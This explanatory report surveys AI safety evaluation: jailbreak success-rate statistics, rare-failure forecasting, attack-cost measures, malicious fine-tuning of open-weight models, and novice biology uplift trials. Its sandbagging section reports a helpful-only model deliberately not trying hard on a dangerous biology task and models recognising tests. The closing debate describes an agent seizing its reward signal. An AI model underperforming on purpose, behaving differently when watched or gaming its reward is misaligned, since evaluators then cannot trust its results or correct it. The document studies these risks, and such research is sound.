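Developers often want to know which of two models is safer. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a model that fails 1 per cent of the time from one that fails half as often. But some comparisons are invalid no matter how large the sample is.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft give two conditions for meaningfully comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that can sensibly be compared (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity). A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would lack conceptual coherence, no matter how many patients took part.

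They find a similar mistake in a study by Huang and colleagues, which reported that Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89 per cent of harmful requests to a Llama 2 model, while the gradient attack GCG succeeded on 31 per cent. Generation Exploitation changes the settings that control how randomly a model chooses its words. For each request, Huang and colleagues drew eight responses at each of 49 settings, and a scoring program chose the most promising of the 392. For GCG, they generated one response per request after 500 steps of optimisation.

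If each response had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, at least one of 392 responses would succeed 98 per cent of the time. Generation Exploitation's 89 per cent is how often at least one of 392 responses succeeds, whereas GCG's 31 per cent is how often a single response succeeds. We can't conclude from the difference that Generation Exploitation is the better attack. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would have given GCG 392 attempts too, using the intermediate strings it produced.

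They then repeated the experiment with 49 responses at every setting. The chance that a single response succeeded stayed near 20 per cent except at the most random settings, but the chance that at least one of the 49 succeeded rose as the settings became more random. This can happen because very different patterns can produce the same average success rate. If 20 out of 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do, 20 per cent of requests succeed whether each is tried once or 49 times. If all 100 requests succeed a fifth of the time, about 20 per cent succeed with one try each, but practically all of them succeed at least once in 49 tries.

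*The Great Pretender* (2026) suggests also counting the requests on which every attempt succeeds. In this example, the count would be 20 if the same 20 requests always work, and about zero if every request works occasionally. An attacker who needs one dangerous answer cares about succeeding at least once, while someone who wants to build a dependable criminal service on a jailbroken model cares more about succeeding every time.

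Repeating a plain request is also a good baseline for judging cleverer attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to a small Llama 2 model, 50 times each, with the model's sampling set to be very random, and succeeded at least once on 83 per cent of them. In an earlier study, the best of 17 published jailbreaks reached 88 per cent on the same model, and most of the others scored below 60 per cent. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

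Measurement can also fail when the requests are not harmful. The same collection of 160 included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues thought only one of its ten requests about political activity clearly broke OpenAI's policy. A model that answers such requests would get a worse score without being less safe.

A judge can distort a comparison between two models even when it is equally accurate on both. Suppose attacks really succeed half the time against both model A and model B. On A's responses, the judge recognises 76 per cent of the successes and wrongly counts 16 per cent of the failures as successes. On B's responses, those rates are 90 and 30 per cent. The judge is right 80 per cent of the time on both models, but it reports a success rate of 46 per cent for A and 60 per cent for B. Testers therefore need to check the judge separately on each model.

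A valid comparison still applies only to the kind of attack tested. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), Cisco attacked 15 commercial models with single prompts and with multi-turn conversations, and the two tests ranked the models differently. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly against single prompts but had the lowest attack success rate in conversations, about 8 per cent. Anthropic's Claude models were the best at refusing single prompts, but multi-turn attacks succeeded against them 11 to 16 per cent of the time.

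### Forecasting failures from near misses

Most red-team scores record only whether each response was harmful. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measure the probability that a query will produce the harmful output, even if the model refuses when they send it. They call this the query's elicitation probability. Two models could both pass 1,000 trials even though one came much closer to failing because its elicitation probabilities were higher.

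The method uses the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a sample to forecast the highest one in a much larger set of queries. It converts each probability *p* into a score, ψ, and fits a straight line.

```
ψ = −ln(−ln p)
ln(share of queries that score above ψ) ≈ a·ψ + b
```

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes such as record floods, gives reasons to expect a straight line at the highest scores. If the line stays straight, the logarithm of the worst probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold, and in the invented example below it halves.

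| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

A tester with 1,000 queries could estimate the top two rows. If she sampled only one response to each query, she would almost certainly see no failures. The bottom two rows are forecasts, and they imply that 100,000 queries will probably include one that produces a failure about a tenth of the time.

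Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for forecasting the worst query, 72 per cent were that close. Their forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample gave forecasts that were too low 72 per cent of the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1 per cent would count as accurate if the true value were 0.1 or 10 per cent.

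In most of these experiments, the harmful output was one fixed sentence, because calculating its probability takes little compute. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku counted as harmful any response that contained a key piece of information. In 75 per cent of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would elicit such a response more than half the time.

The forecasts assume that future queries come from the same source as the tested ones. In these experiments, another language model wrote all the queries from fixed instructions. An attacker who learns from refusals breaks this assumption. The longest forecasts also covered only about a thousand times as many queries as the test, while popular models receive billions. Jones and colleagues think the method would work at that scale, but haven't tested it.

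### Does every safeguard have a hole?

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that "no finite set of guardrails" can resist every adversarial prompt. This result might seem to make such testing unnecessary. The proof, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which showed that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026.

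The theorem concerns checkers, programs that accept a statement only if it is true and they can verify a proof of it. For any checker, some true statement about the prompts a policy forbids has no proof that the checker can verify. The main version assumes unlimited prompt length and computing power. The policy must also forbid infinitely many prompts, which Vassilev justifies by noting that anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt with harmless text.

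In the proof, the statement that can't be verified is "every program that outputs prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". Only finitely many programs are *n* bits or shorter, so this is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. If the checker could verify it for one of them, somebody could write a program that goes through prompts and proofs until the checker accepts a proof, and then prints the matching prompt. The program would need a fixed amount of code plus the number *n*, which takes only about 20 bits to write if *n* is a million, so the whole program might be a few thousand bits long. But it would print a prompt that no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction.

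This is much narrower than NIST's announcement suggests. A filter can block a prompt without computing the length of the shortest program that prints it. Vassilev's preprint defines the forbidden prompts as those that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", so the prompts in the proof don't get through. A filter that blocks every prompt is also finite, and no jailbreak can evade it, though it would have no practical use.

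Vassilev's conclusion that every useful system has a jailbreak also depends on the premise that no finite set of rules can separate all the harmful requests from those a useful system should answer. He supports this premise with examples of ambiguous language. A question about how people break banks' encryption, for instance, could come from a historian, a student or a thief. These examples are reasons to believe the premise, but they don't prove it, even when combined with the theorem.

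A second version of the theorem covers real systems, which limit prompt length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete list of the harmful ones could exist in principle, but it would be far too long for anyone to compile.

Even if every system has a jailbreak, attackers may not be able to find it. Vassilev stresses that his proof gives no method for finding one, and that defenders can keep searching for new attacks and updating their safeguards. In NIST's announcement, he also recommends planning how to recover from a successful attack. His stated goal is to make finding an attack take more resources than attackers have. A developer can measure progress towards this goal without proving that no attack exists.

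### Measuring the cost of an attack

Testers who break every system they examine, as Xander Davies's team has, can still compare systems by how much effort each one takes to break. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures that effort in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. It plots the share of an attack's attempts that have succeeded as the average computation used per prompt increases. The plot shows how much computation the attack needs to reach a chosen level of risk.

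Suppose an attack breaks two models on 60 per cent of prompts within 100 queries per prompt. It reaches 50 per cent after two queries per prompt on the first model and after 90 on the second. The final success rates are equal, but reaching 50 per cent takes 45 times as many queries on the second model. Query counts alone can mislead, though, because different attacks can use vastly different amounts of computation per query.

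If an attack never reaches the chosen level within its budget, *Risk Under Pressure* records the required budget as infinite. This is only a convention, because the search may have stopped just short of success, or a different attack might have succeeded on a small budget. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) borrows a more informative approach from medical statistics, where researchers must account for patients who are still alive when a trial ends. It plots the share of harmful goals that testers have achieved after each new strategy. It treats the remaining goals as unachieved up to the last strategy tried and makes no claim about what would have happened later.

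Other measures combine effort and success rate into one number. *TRACE* (2026) divides the average effort per goal by the success rate, so if testers use 20 queries per goal and succeed on 10 per cent of goals, each success takes 200 queries. Dividing this by the figure for the undefended model shows how many times more effort an attack takes against the defence. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) gives a success less credit the more steps it takes. Its score can be hard to interpret, because an attack that works rarely but quickly may score the same as one that works often but slowly.

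An average cost per jailbreak can also misrepresent what an attacker has to spend, because, as Timm and colleagues point out, she may need only one. If $1,000 of searching finds 100 jailbreaks, the average cost is $10. But if all 100 are small variations on the same trick, she may have to spend several hundred dollars before she finds the first. Timm and colleagues therefore estimated that cost separately.

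None of these measures covers everything an attack requires. Computing costs leave out the time of skilled people and the work of replacing banned accounts. They are also a poor guide to what the next attacker would spend, since that attacker may be able to copy a published jailbreak for free. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a rating system that scores how easy a jailbreak is to discover separately from how easy it is to use. The system gives most weight to what the attacker gains beyond existing tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, so an easy jailbreak that provides nothing new would get a low rating.

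### What a safety case must add

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If the evidence includes a null result, the case must show that the testers could have found a failure, ideally by reporting how often the same procedure broke a model known to be unsafe. It must also explain why the test attacks were at least as good as those the developer expects from real attackers. For very rare harms, Kaur wants developers to say that no feasible number of clean trials would be enough, and what other evidence they rely on.

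The case must then connect the chance of a successful attack to the harm that would result. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) does this with a simulation. Its inputs include how many people will try to misuse the model in a given period, how long they will persist, how likely they are to succeed with and without the safeguards, and how much damage each success would cause. The simulation also includes a date on which somebody releases a universal jailbreak. From then on, people already trying to misuse the model keep their progress and continue as if the safeguards were gone.

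A simplified example with invented numbers shows why that date matters. Suppose 200 people a year try to use a model to cause a particular harm, and safeguards cut the share who succeed from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, or from ten people a year to one. If a universal jailbreak becomes public halfway through the year and the developer doesn't fix it, the expected number of successes is 0.5 in the first half and 5 in the second, or 5.5 in total. If the developer fixes it within a week, the total is about 1.2.

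A clean red-team exercise could help support the figure of 0.5 per cent. It provides no evidence about how many people will try, how much damage each success would do, or whether the developer would notice a public jailbreak and fix it within a week. The developer could test the last directly by having someone release a jailbreak in a drill and timing the response.

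## How do evaluators estimate the most harm a model could enable?

Red-teaming tests whether attackers can break a model's safeguards, but a safety case also needs an estimate of how much the model could help them afterwards. Suppose attackers need a week to jailbreak either of two models. Once jailbroken, the first repeats information found in any library, while the second corrects the user's mistakes at every step. The second model is far more dangerous, even though a red team would have given both the same score.

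Evaluators often assume that the safeguards have failed and measure only what a user could do next. They do this because skilled testers often find a jailbreak eventually, and anyone who downloads a model's published weights can train its refusals away. The result also shows how strong the safeguards need to be, since a model that adds nothing to what a search engine offers hardly needs any. In Phuong's terms, these are reasons to focus on the bad case. They don't imply that most users have a jailbreak.

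The quantity of interest is uplift, the increase in what people can achieve with the model compared with the tools they already have.

### Drawing out a capability

Evaluators call the work of getting a model's best performance elicitation. They usually begin by removing refusals, because a model that declines to answer would score zero even on a subject it knows well. Developers make "helpful-only" versions for this purpose, which lack the usual training to refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes several tests on an early helpful-only version. Anthropic did not directly compare this version's abilities with those of the final model, but expected them to be similar.

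Evaluators also supply experts and tools. In one of Anthropic's exercises, each of five teams had a biologist with a PhD, an operations expert and someone skilled at using language models. In another test, Anthropic gave a model two hours to work on a biological design problem. It then gave the model reports and scores for eight attempts by an earlier model, and 24 hours to improve on those attempts. The model's results rose on all but one measure, so the two-hour test had understated what it could do.

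The most demanding method is to train the model further on the harmful skill. Developers who publish a model's weights have particular reason to try this, because attackers can do the same and the developers can't recall the weights once they are public.

### OpenAI's open-weight study

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. They call this malicious fine-tuning and describe it in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Developers of earlier open models had instead reported how reliably those models refused dangerous requests, although attackers could remove the refusals.

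In the researchers' threat model, the attacker had expertise in machine learning, the ability to collect specialist data, and at least a million dollars for computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They simulated this attacker using OpenAI's most effective internal reinforcement learning methods.

The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without lowering its scores on general tests. They then trained a version for biology with a web browser, specialist question sets, and exercises in finding errors that another model had inserted into laboratory protocols. They trained a version for computer security on 264 competition puzzles, giving it a browser and a command line but blocking websites that contained the answers.

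Wallace and colleagues compared the results with those of OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged below its "High" level of danger. In biology, High means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. They also compared the biology version with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, to see how much the release would add to what attackers could already download.

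| Fine-tuned model compared with | Biology | Computer security |
|---|---|---|
| The original gpt-oss-120b | Large gains on several tests, partly because it stopped refusing | Slight gain, within the margin of error |
| OpenAI o3 | One point better on one test, worse on the others | No better on any test |
| Three open models | Generally the best, often by a small margin | Not compared |

The released model scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned version beat the researchers' estimate of expert performance on them, but it did worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols. In outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the fine-tuned version did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

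Training made little difference in computer security, where the original model had never refused the test questions. Neither it nor o3 succeeded on simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimate that solving three-quarters of the professional-level puzzles would take 367 attempts at each. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts in private, but making them on somebody else's live system would probably attract attention.

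OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached High capability in either field. OpenAI released the model.

This test may have understated the worst case. Wallace and colleagues concede that their training data was small and left out some skills, and that more elaborate tools might have raised the scores. OpenAI had also removed about half of some biological material from the original training data, and an attacker might put it back. Doing so may not help much, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, whose training data had not been reduced in the same way.

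METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the study's methods and made 17 recommendations, but OpenAI's guidelines restricted it to suggestions that the company could carry out in 14 business days. An attacker who has the model's weights faces no such deadline and can combine the model with tools that appear years later. The study's worst case therefore covers only what one kind of well-funded attacker could have done in August 2025.

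The comparison with other open models probably overestimates how much danger gpt-oss would add, because the researchers fine-tuned only their own model and so underestimated how dangerous the others could become.

Wallace and colleagues point out that comparing each release with existing models can also hide a gradual rise in risk, so they want developers to consider the absolute risk as well. If each of ten releases scores three points more than the one before, no single release looks important, but the last is 30 points above the starting level.

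### Underperformance, deliberate or not

Estimates are too low when evaluators fail to elicit a model's full capabilities. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a study in which novices worked on biology problems at a computer, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices were not using the models' full capabilities, and more skilled users might have gained more.

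A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities to avoid the restrictions its developer could impose after a high score. Anthropic looked for signs of this in 2,440 transcripts from tests of Mythos 5 in AI research, biology and computer security. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, graded each transcript, and a researcher read the nine whose grades exceeded set limits.

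In two of the nine cases, the helpful-only version decided not to try too hard on a dangerous part of a biology task. In six others it considered refusing but went ahead, and in the last the model merely declined to cheat on a speed test. Anthropic found no worrying case in the final Mythos 5 and thought the helpful-only version's hesitation had probably not affected Anthropic's conclusions much. However, the check could detect only underperformance that left a sign in the transcript. Testing the check would require a positive control, such as a model that developers had trained to underperform without mentioning it.

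### Can a model recognise a test?

A model has to recognise tests to underperform only in them. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) had 12 models judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Its score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. Four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, and the leading commercial models also scored well above chance. On some benchmarks, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave transcripts an average probability above 83 per cent of coming from a test.

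Models less often say that they suspect a test. *The Evaluation Differential* cites one of Anthropic's evaluations, in which Claude Opus 4.7 did so in about 9 per cent of transcripts. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats the frequency of such remarks as a lower bound on how often models recognise tests, because a model can recognise a test without writing this down.

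For Mythos 5, Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity and asked it afterwards whether each conversation had been a test. Every method indicated that the model often recognised Anthropic's simulated conversations as tests, and did so least often when they were based on real programming sessions. But the methods agreed only weakly about which conversations the model had recognised.

Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites two differing results. When Schoen and colleagues added or removed models' thoughts about being tested, the rate of covert action changed. Knecht and colleagues found that similar changes had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. Anthropic suppressed three internal signals linked to test recognition in Mythos 5. Only one of these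 changes clearly reduced talk of testing and increased misbehaviour, and changes to some unrelated signals increased misbehaviour about as much.

Most of this evidence concerns whether models behave better in tests, not whether they hide their skills. If a model recognises a test, the estimate of harm could also be too high. In one biology test, part of the reason the helpful-only Mythos 5 gave for helping was that it seemed to be in an evaluation, so it might have helped a real attacker less. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

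### From good answers to laboratory work

Estimates can also be too high because answering questions about a dangerous task is easier than doing it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Participants worked alone on five tasks over eight weeks in summer 2025. The three core tasks, including growing cells and producing a harmless virus, together represented the work of making a virus.

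Seventy-seven participants could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent).

This difference could easily be due to chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have done anything from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had designed the trial expecting success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent.

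Kaur's likelihood ratio shows that such a null result is only weak evidence that AI has no effect. The trial would find no significant difference about 64 per cent of the time if AI doubled the odds, and about 95 per cent of the time if AI had no effect. The ratio is about 0.67, so someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should still give the doubling a probability of about 40 per cent.

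Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3 per cent in the internet group, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4. The uncertainty range, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes 1, which would mean no effect. Even the upper end is well below the 4.16-fold gain in accuracy that Zhang reports for problems solved at a computer.

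One possible explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people usually learn by watching and doing. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But the models also frequently gave participants incorrect advice, according to Rodriguez, Mak and Admans in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 analysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. Rodriguez and colleagues report that model accuracy has risen since mid-2025, which could remove that obstacle, but only another trial could show whether novices would now complete the work more often.

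Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience is a weak defence against misuse, because the simplest route requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives their argument some support, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without AI, far more than the organisers expected.

Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate. Newer models, better tools, and practice in using them could help novices more. But in other respects the trial was easier than real misuse, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project.

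### Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5

Developers have to make release decisions with mixed evidence. Anthropic's policy sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training produce and use a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

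When Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 without safeguards in June 2026, some of the strongest evidence for CB-2 came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an invented disease. Three of the teams included specialists in plant disease, but two of the other three teams outperformed all of them. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

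With only six teams, the non-specialists would take the top two places one time in five even if specialist knowledge made no difference, so the result doesn't show that they were better. It is consistent, however, with Anthropic's concern that the model may have made specialist knowledge unnecessary. All six teams used the model, so the exercise can't show how the non-specialists would have done without it.

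Other evidence counted against CB-2. The five teams that planned catastrophic attacks reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. Reviewers found that the model made overoptimistic plans, rarely produced new ideas, and sometimes carried out a plan after noticing its flaws. Anthropic could not test in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work.

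Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but called the judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models. It also said that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Both can be true because a model can speed up a team of experts even if it cannot replace the rarest of them.

Anthropic still responded to the finding of uplift by limiting Mythos 5 to vetted partners and adding new filters for advanced biology to Fable 5, the public version of the same model. In September, it judged the successor, Mythos 5.1, to be below CB-2 "with some uncertainty" and kept the same biological safeguards on that model's public version.

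### When a danger is not ruled out

Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having crossed CB-1, the lower threshold, but doesn't claim to have proved it. The automated tests alone would not have established whether the model had crossed it.

| Automated test | Mythos 5's result | Level that Anthropic set |
|---|---|---|
| First long virology task | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Second long virology task | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.56 | 0.221 (expert average) |
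| Design task with ten cases | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Two results are above the set levels and two are below, so a developer who required proof of danger might have left the model unclassified. Anthropic reasoned that it had not ruled out CB-1 for several earlier models, that Mythos 5 was generally stronger, and that expert testers had found it very capable. Anthropic would therefore classify the model as CB-1 "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". This classification brings filters, limits on access, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and protection against theft of the weights.

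A simple calculation shows when such a default makes sense.

```
q = probability that the model has the dangerous capability
H = expected harm if it does and has no safeguards
e = share of that harm that the safeguards would prevent
C = cost of the safeguards

use the safeguards if  q · e · H > C,  that is, if  q > C / (e · H)
```

Suppose the safeguards cost 1 unit, the expected harm if the model has the capability is 100 units, and the safeguards would prevent 80 per cent of that harm. The developer should use them whenever *q*, the probability that the model has the capability, is above 1/80, or 1.25 per cent. If testing leaves *q* at 10 per cent, the model probably lacks the capability, but the safeguards would still prevent 8 units of expected harm, eight times their cost.

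To justify dropping them, the developer would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 0.11, as strong as one clean campaign in Kaur's example. If no feasible test could provide such evidence, each new model would get the same classification as the last.

Anthropic did not apply the same default to CB-2. It wrote that replacing world-class experts may now be possible in a few areas, so it had not ruled out the danger. It still judged that the model fell short of the CB-2 threshold, but it added filters anyway. In the formula, greater possible harm lowers the probability needed to justify safeguards. Requiring stronger evidence for CB-2 than for CB-1 therefore makes sense only if the extra safeguards would be much more burdensome or prevent a smaller share of the harm.

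## Is training an AI system like defending against an attacker?

The tests described so far start with a finished model. But a model gets its aims and habits from training, when there may be no attacker. People disagree about whether developers should still assume an adversary during training. If they should, a method that usually produces a well-behaved model may not be good enough. Otherwise, much of the reasoning borrowed from security applies only after release.

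Yudkowsky argues for the analogy in *AI safety mindset*, a page on Arbital, a reference website about mathematics and AI. He argues that anyone who gives a powerful optimiser a goal is implicitly claiming that no unwanted outcome would score better than the intended one. To check this, the designer has to look for strange outcomes much as an attacker looks for strange inputs. He grants that the situations differ, because an AI system should not be an adversary if everything goes right.

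One of his examples comes from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who thought that an AI rewarded for getting better at compressing its sensory data would do science and create art. Both can help with compression, but the AI would score far higher by building devices that encrypt endless strings of zeros and then reveal the key. Each string looks random until the AI sees the key, and then it can be compressed to almost nothing.

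Another example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that does whatever will bring it the most reward. Hutter imagined that its makers would control the reward signal and use it to train the agent. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI would get more reward by seizing control of the signal. This would not be a malfunction, since AIXI pursues only reward.

Yudkowsky compares ordinary engineering and security by their logical form. The third line below extends the comparison to an AI system's goal.

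```
bridge:          some design stands up
secure system:   some design withstands every attack the opponent can find
goal for an AI:  some goal ranks an acceptable outcome above every
                 unacceptable outcome the AI can find
```

A bridge builder needs only one design that works, but someone defending a system against an attacker or training an AI system has to rule out every failure in a large set, and something else will be searching that set for one.

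Yudkowsky thinks people can't obtain security that would stop a superintelligence from achieving its goals, so they should avoid creating one they would need to outwit. His proposed "Omni Test" is whether the AI would hurt people if it knew everything and could do anything. If it would, he thinks its designers have built the wrong AI. They should never let it run a search that would harm them if it succeeded, even if they expect it to find nothing. He compares this to a space probe whose software would crash if seven planets lined up. NASA would fix the software without first calculating how likely that alignment was.

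A commenter on the page accepted that designers should assume a maximiser may maximise very well. But the commenter thought the page hardly defended its stronger claim, that training a network to do something impressive may produce a hostile superintelligence with aims of its own. This is a fair criticism of the examples, because AIXI maximises reward by definition, whereas a network that training has selected for high scores need not be trying to get them.

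One commenter replies with the example of evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced humans who mostly want other things. Pope and Carlsmith, whose views appear below, both object that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have made them want it. Language models, by contrast, learn concepts such as honesty from human writing, and developers can then reward honest behaviour directly.

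### Pope's objections

In 2023 Quintin Pope published a long reply to Yudkowsky. Pope works on alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and he put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 5 per cent. He begins by observing that most fields are unlike computer security. If the security mindset helped with many other hard problems, he argues, more people would already have it. He also thinks that applying it to raising a child would be terrible. Machine learning has its own oddities, such as networks that often keep working after their parts are swapped around.

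This is a reason not to accept the analogy automatically, but it doesn't establish whether training is one of the exceptions. Raising children is an imperfect comparison too, because parents don't have to design a child's capacity to learn from people.

He also objects that when developers train a model to have good values, there is usually no intelligence looking for flaws in their method. Users may attack a chatbot after its release, but the chatbot doesn't try to jailbreak itself or steer ordinary conversations towards inputs that would make it misbehave.

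A 99 per cent success rate therefore means different things in security and in AI training. A filter that blocks 99 per cent of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers will adapt. Pope expects a training technique that produces an AI with acceptable values 99 per cent of the time to keep doing so, because gradient descent won't change to defeat it. This is the earlier distinction between whether a flaw exists and how often it occurs.

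But the 99 per cent could refer to training runs or to actions. If it refers to runs, a developer who trains ten models has about a 10 per cent chance of producing at least one bad one. If it refers to actions, a single model that takes a million actions will take about 10,000 bad ones. Pope means runs, and suggests improving on 99 per cent by training several models and looking for inputs on which they disagree. If failures were independent, both models would be bad in only one in 10,000 pairs. But models trained on the same data with the same mistaken reward could easily fail together, like the seven hidden keys in Yudkowsky's password example.

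Pope also argues that good values don't require perfect robustness. Extreme pain, hunger or exhaustion could make any decent person act badly, yet we don't conclude that everyone has bad values. He judges a system by whether it steers towards or away from the inputs that would corrupt it. People try to avoid being tortured into acting against their morals, and an AI that knew its own weaknesses and cared about its values would likewise protect itself. He thought ChatGPT and GPT-4 already had weak preferences of this kind.

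His evidence was what those models wrote when he asked them about such inputs, which is a poor guide to what they would do. A system must also recognise a corrupting input to avoid it. The email assistants that Nasr and colleagues attacked often failed to do so because the malicious instruction looked like a necessary step in the user's task. Human fallibility isn't entirely reassuring either, since an attacker can try thousands of inputs on fresh copies of a model but can't restart a person after each failed attempt.

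Pope accepts that a sufficiently bad failure of training would create a real adversary, the misaligned AI, but he argues that this AI can't interfere with training before it exists. He and Yudkowsky agree that developers should avoid creating hostile systems, though Pope thinks this is much easier than Yudkowsky does.

### Systems that think back

One of Pope's critics replied that computer security differs from ordinary software engineering because the system "thinks back". Pope answered that the laws governing training do not think back, and the critic agreed but said that the resulting AI does. On this view, training is a neutral search for a program that scores well on the chosen data and scoring rule. The critic thought that most choices of data and rule would not produce an aligned AI, so developers need the security mindset to choose well.

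Pope thinks developers have already made a lot of progress towards this target, and cites research on the language model RoBERTa as evidence. After a little initial training on text, the model tended to learn shortcuts that happened to fit a small set of examples. After more of this training, it was more likely to learn the grammatical rule behind them. This is evidence that additional training can make models generalise more in the way people intend, though choosing the right grammatical rule is very different from choosing the right aims.

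The two sides therefore agree that a misaligned AI that understands its situation is an adversary, but disagree about how often training produces one. A model that acquired a hostile aim halfway through training might behave well from then on to protect that aim, in which case the first half of training would fit Pope's description and the second half Yudkowsky's. Pope doubts that gradient descent would produce such a model, partly because he thinks the usual arguments for expecting one rely too much on evolution and on unproven claims about what gradient descent favours.

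### Learning that an assumption is false

*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* defends the analogy without assuming a hostile AI. Developers make assumptions about their data and what the training process will teach. If one of these assumptions is false, a system that learns better than the developers do may discover this, or discover facts that follow from it. The developers would then be safer with a system that learned less well. Since people normally want an opponent to be less capable, the essay concludes that the developers are in an adversarial situation.

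Suppose developers train an AI to write code by rewarding fast programs and penalising any security holes they notice. If they give full marks to a program with a hole they can't see, they have rewarded the AI for writing holes that its reviewers miss, even if the AI didn't plan this.

The essay also describes an experiment in which the biologist Michael Wade repeatedly selected insect populations that had few adults. One might have hoped for insects that bred with restraint. In some populations the insects ate more of the eggs and larvae, while in others they developed more slowly or were less fertile. The results varied because Wade's criterion could be met in several ways, not because anything was trying to thwart him. The lower fertility was close to the hoped-for result, so the experiment shows that selection can produce unintended solutions but doesn't always produce the nastiest one.

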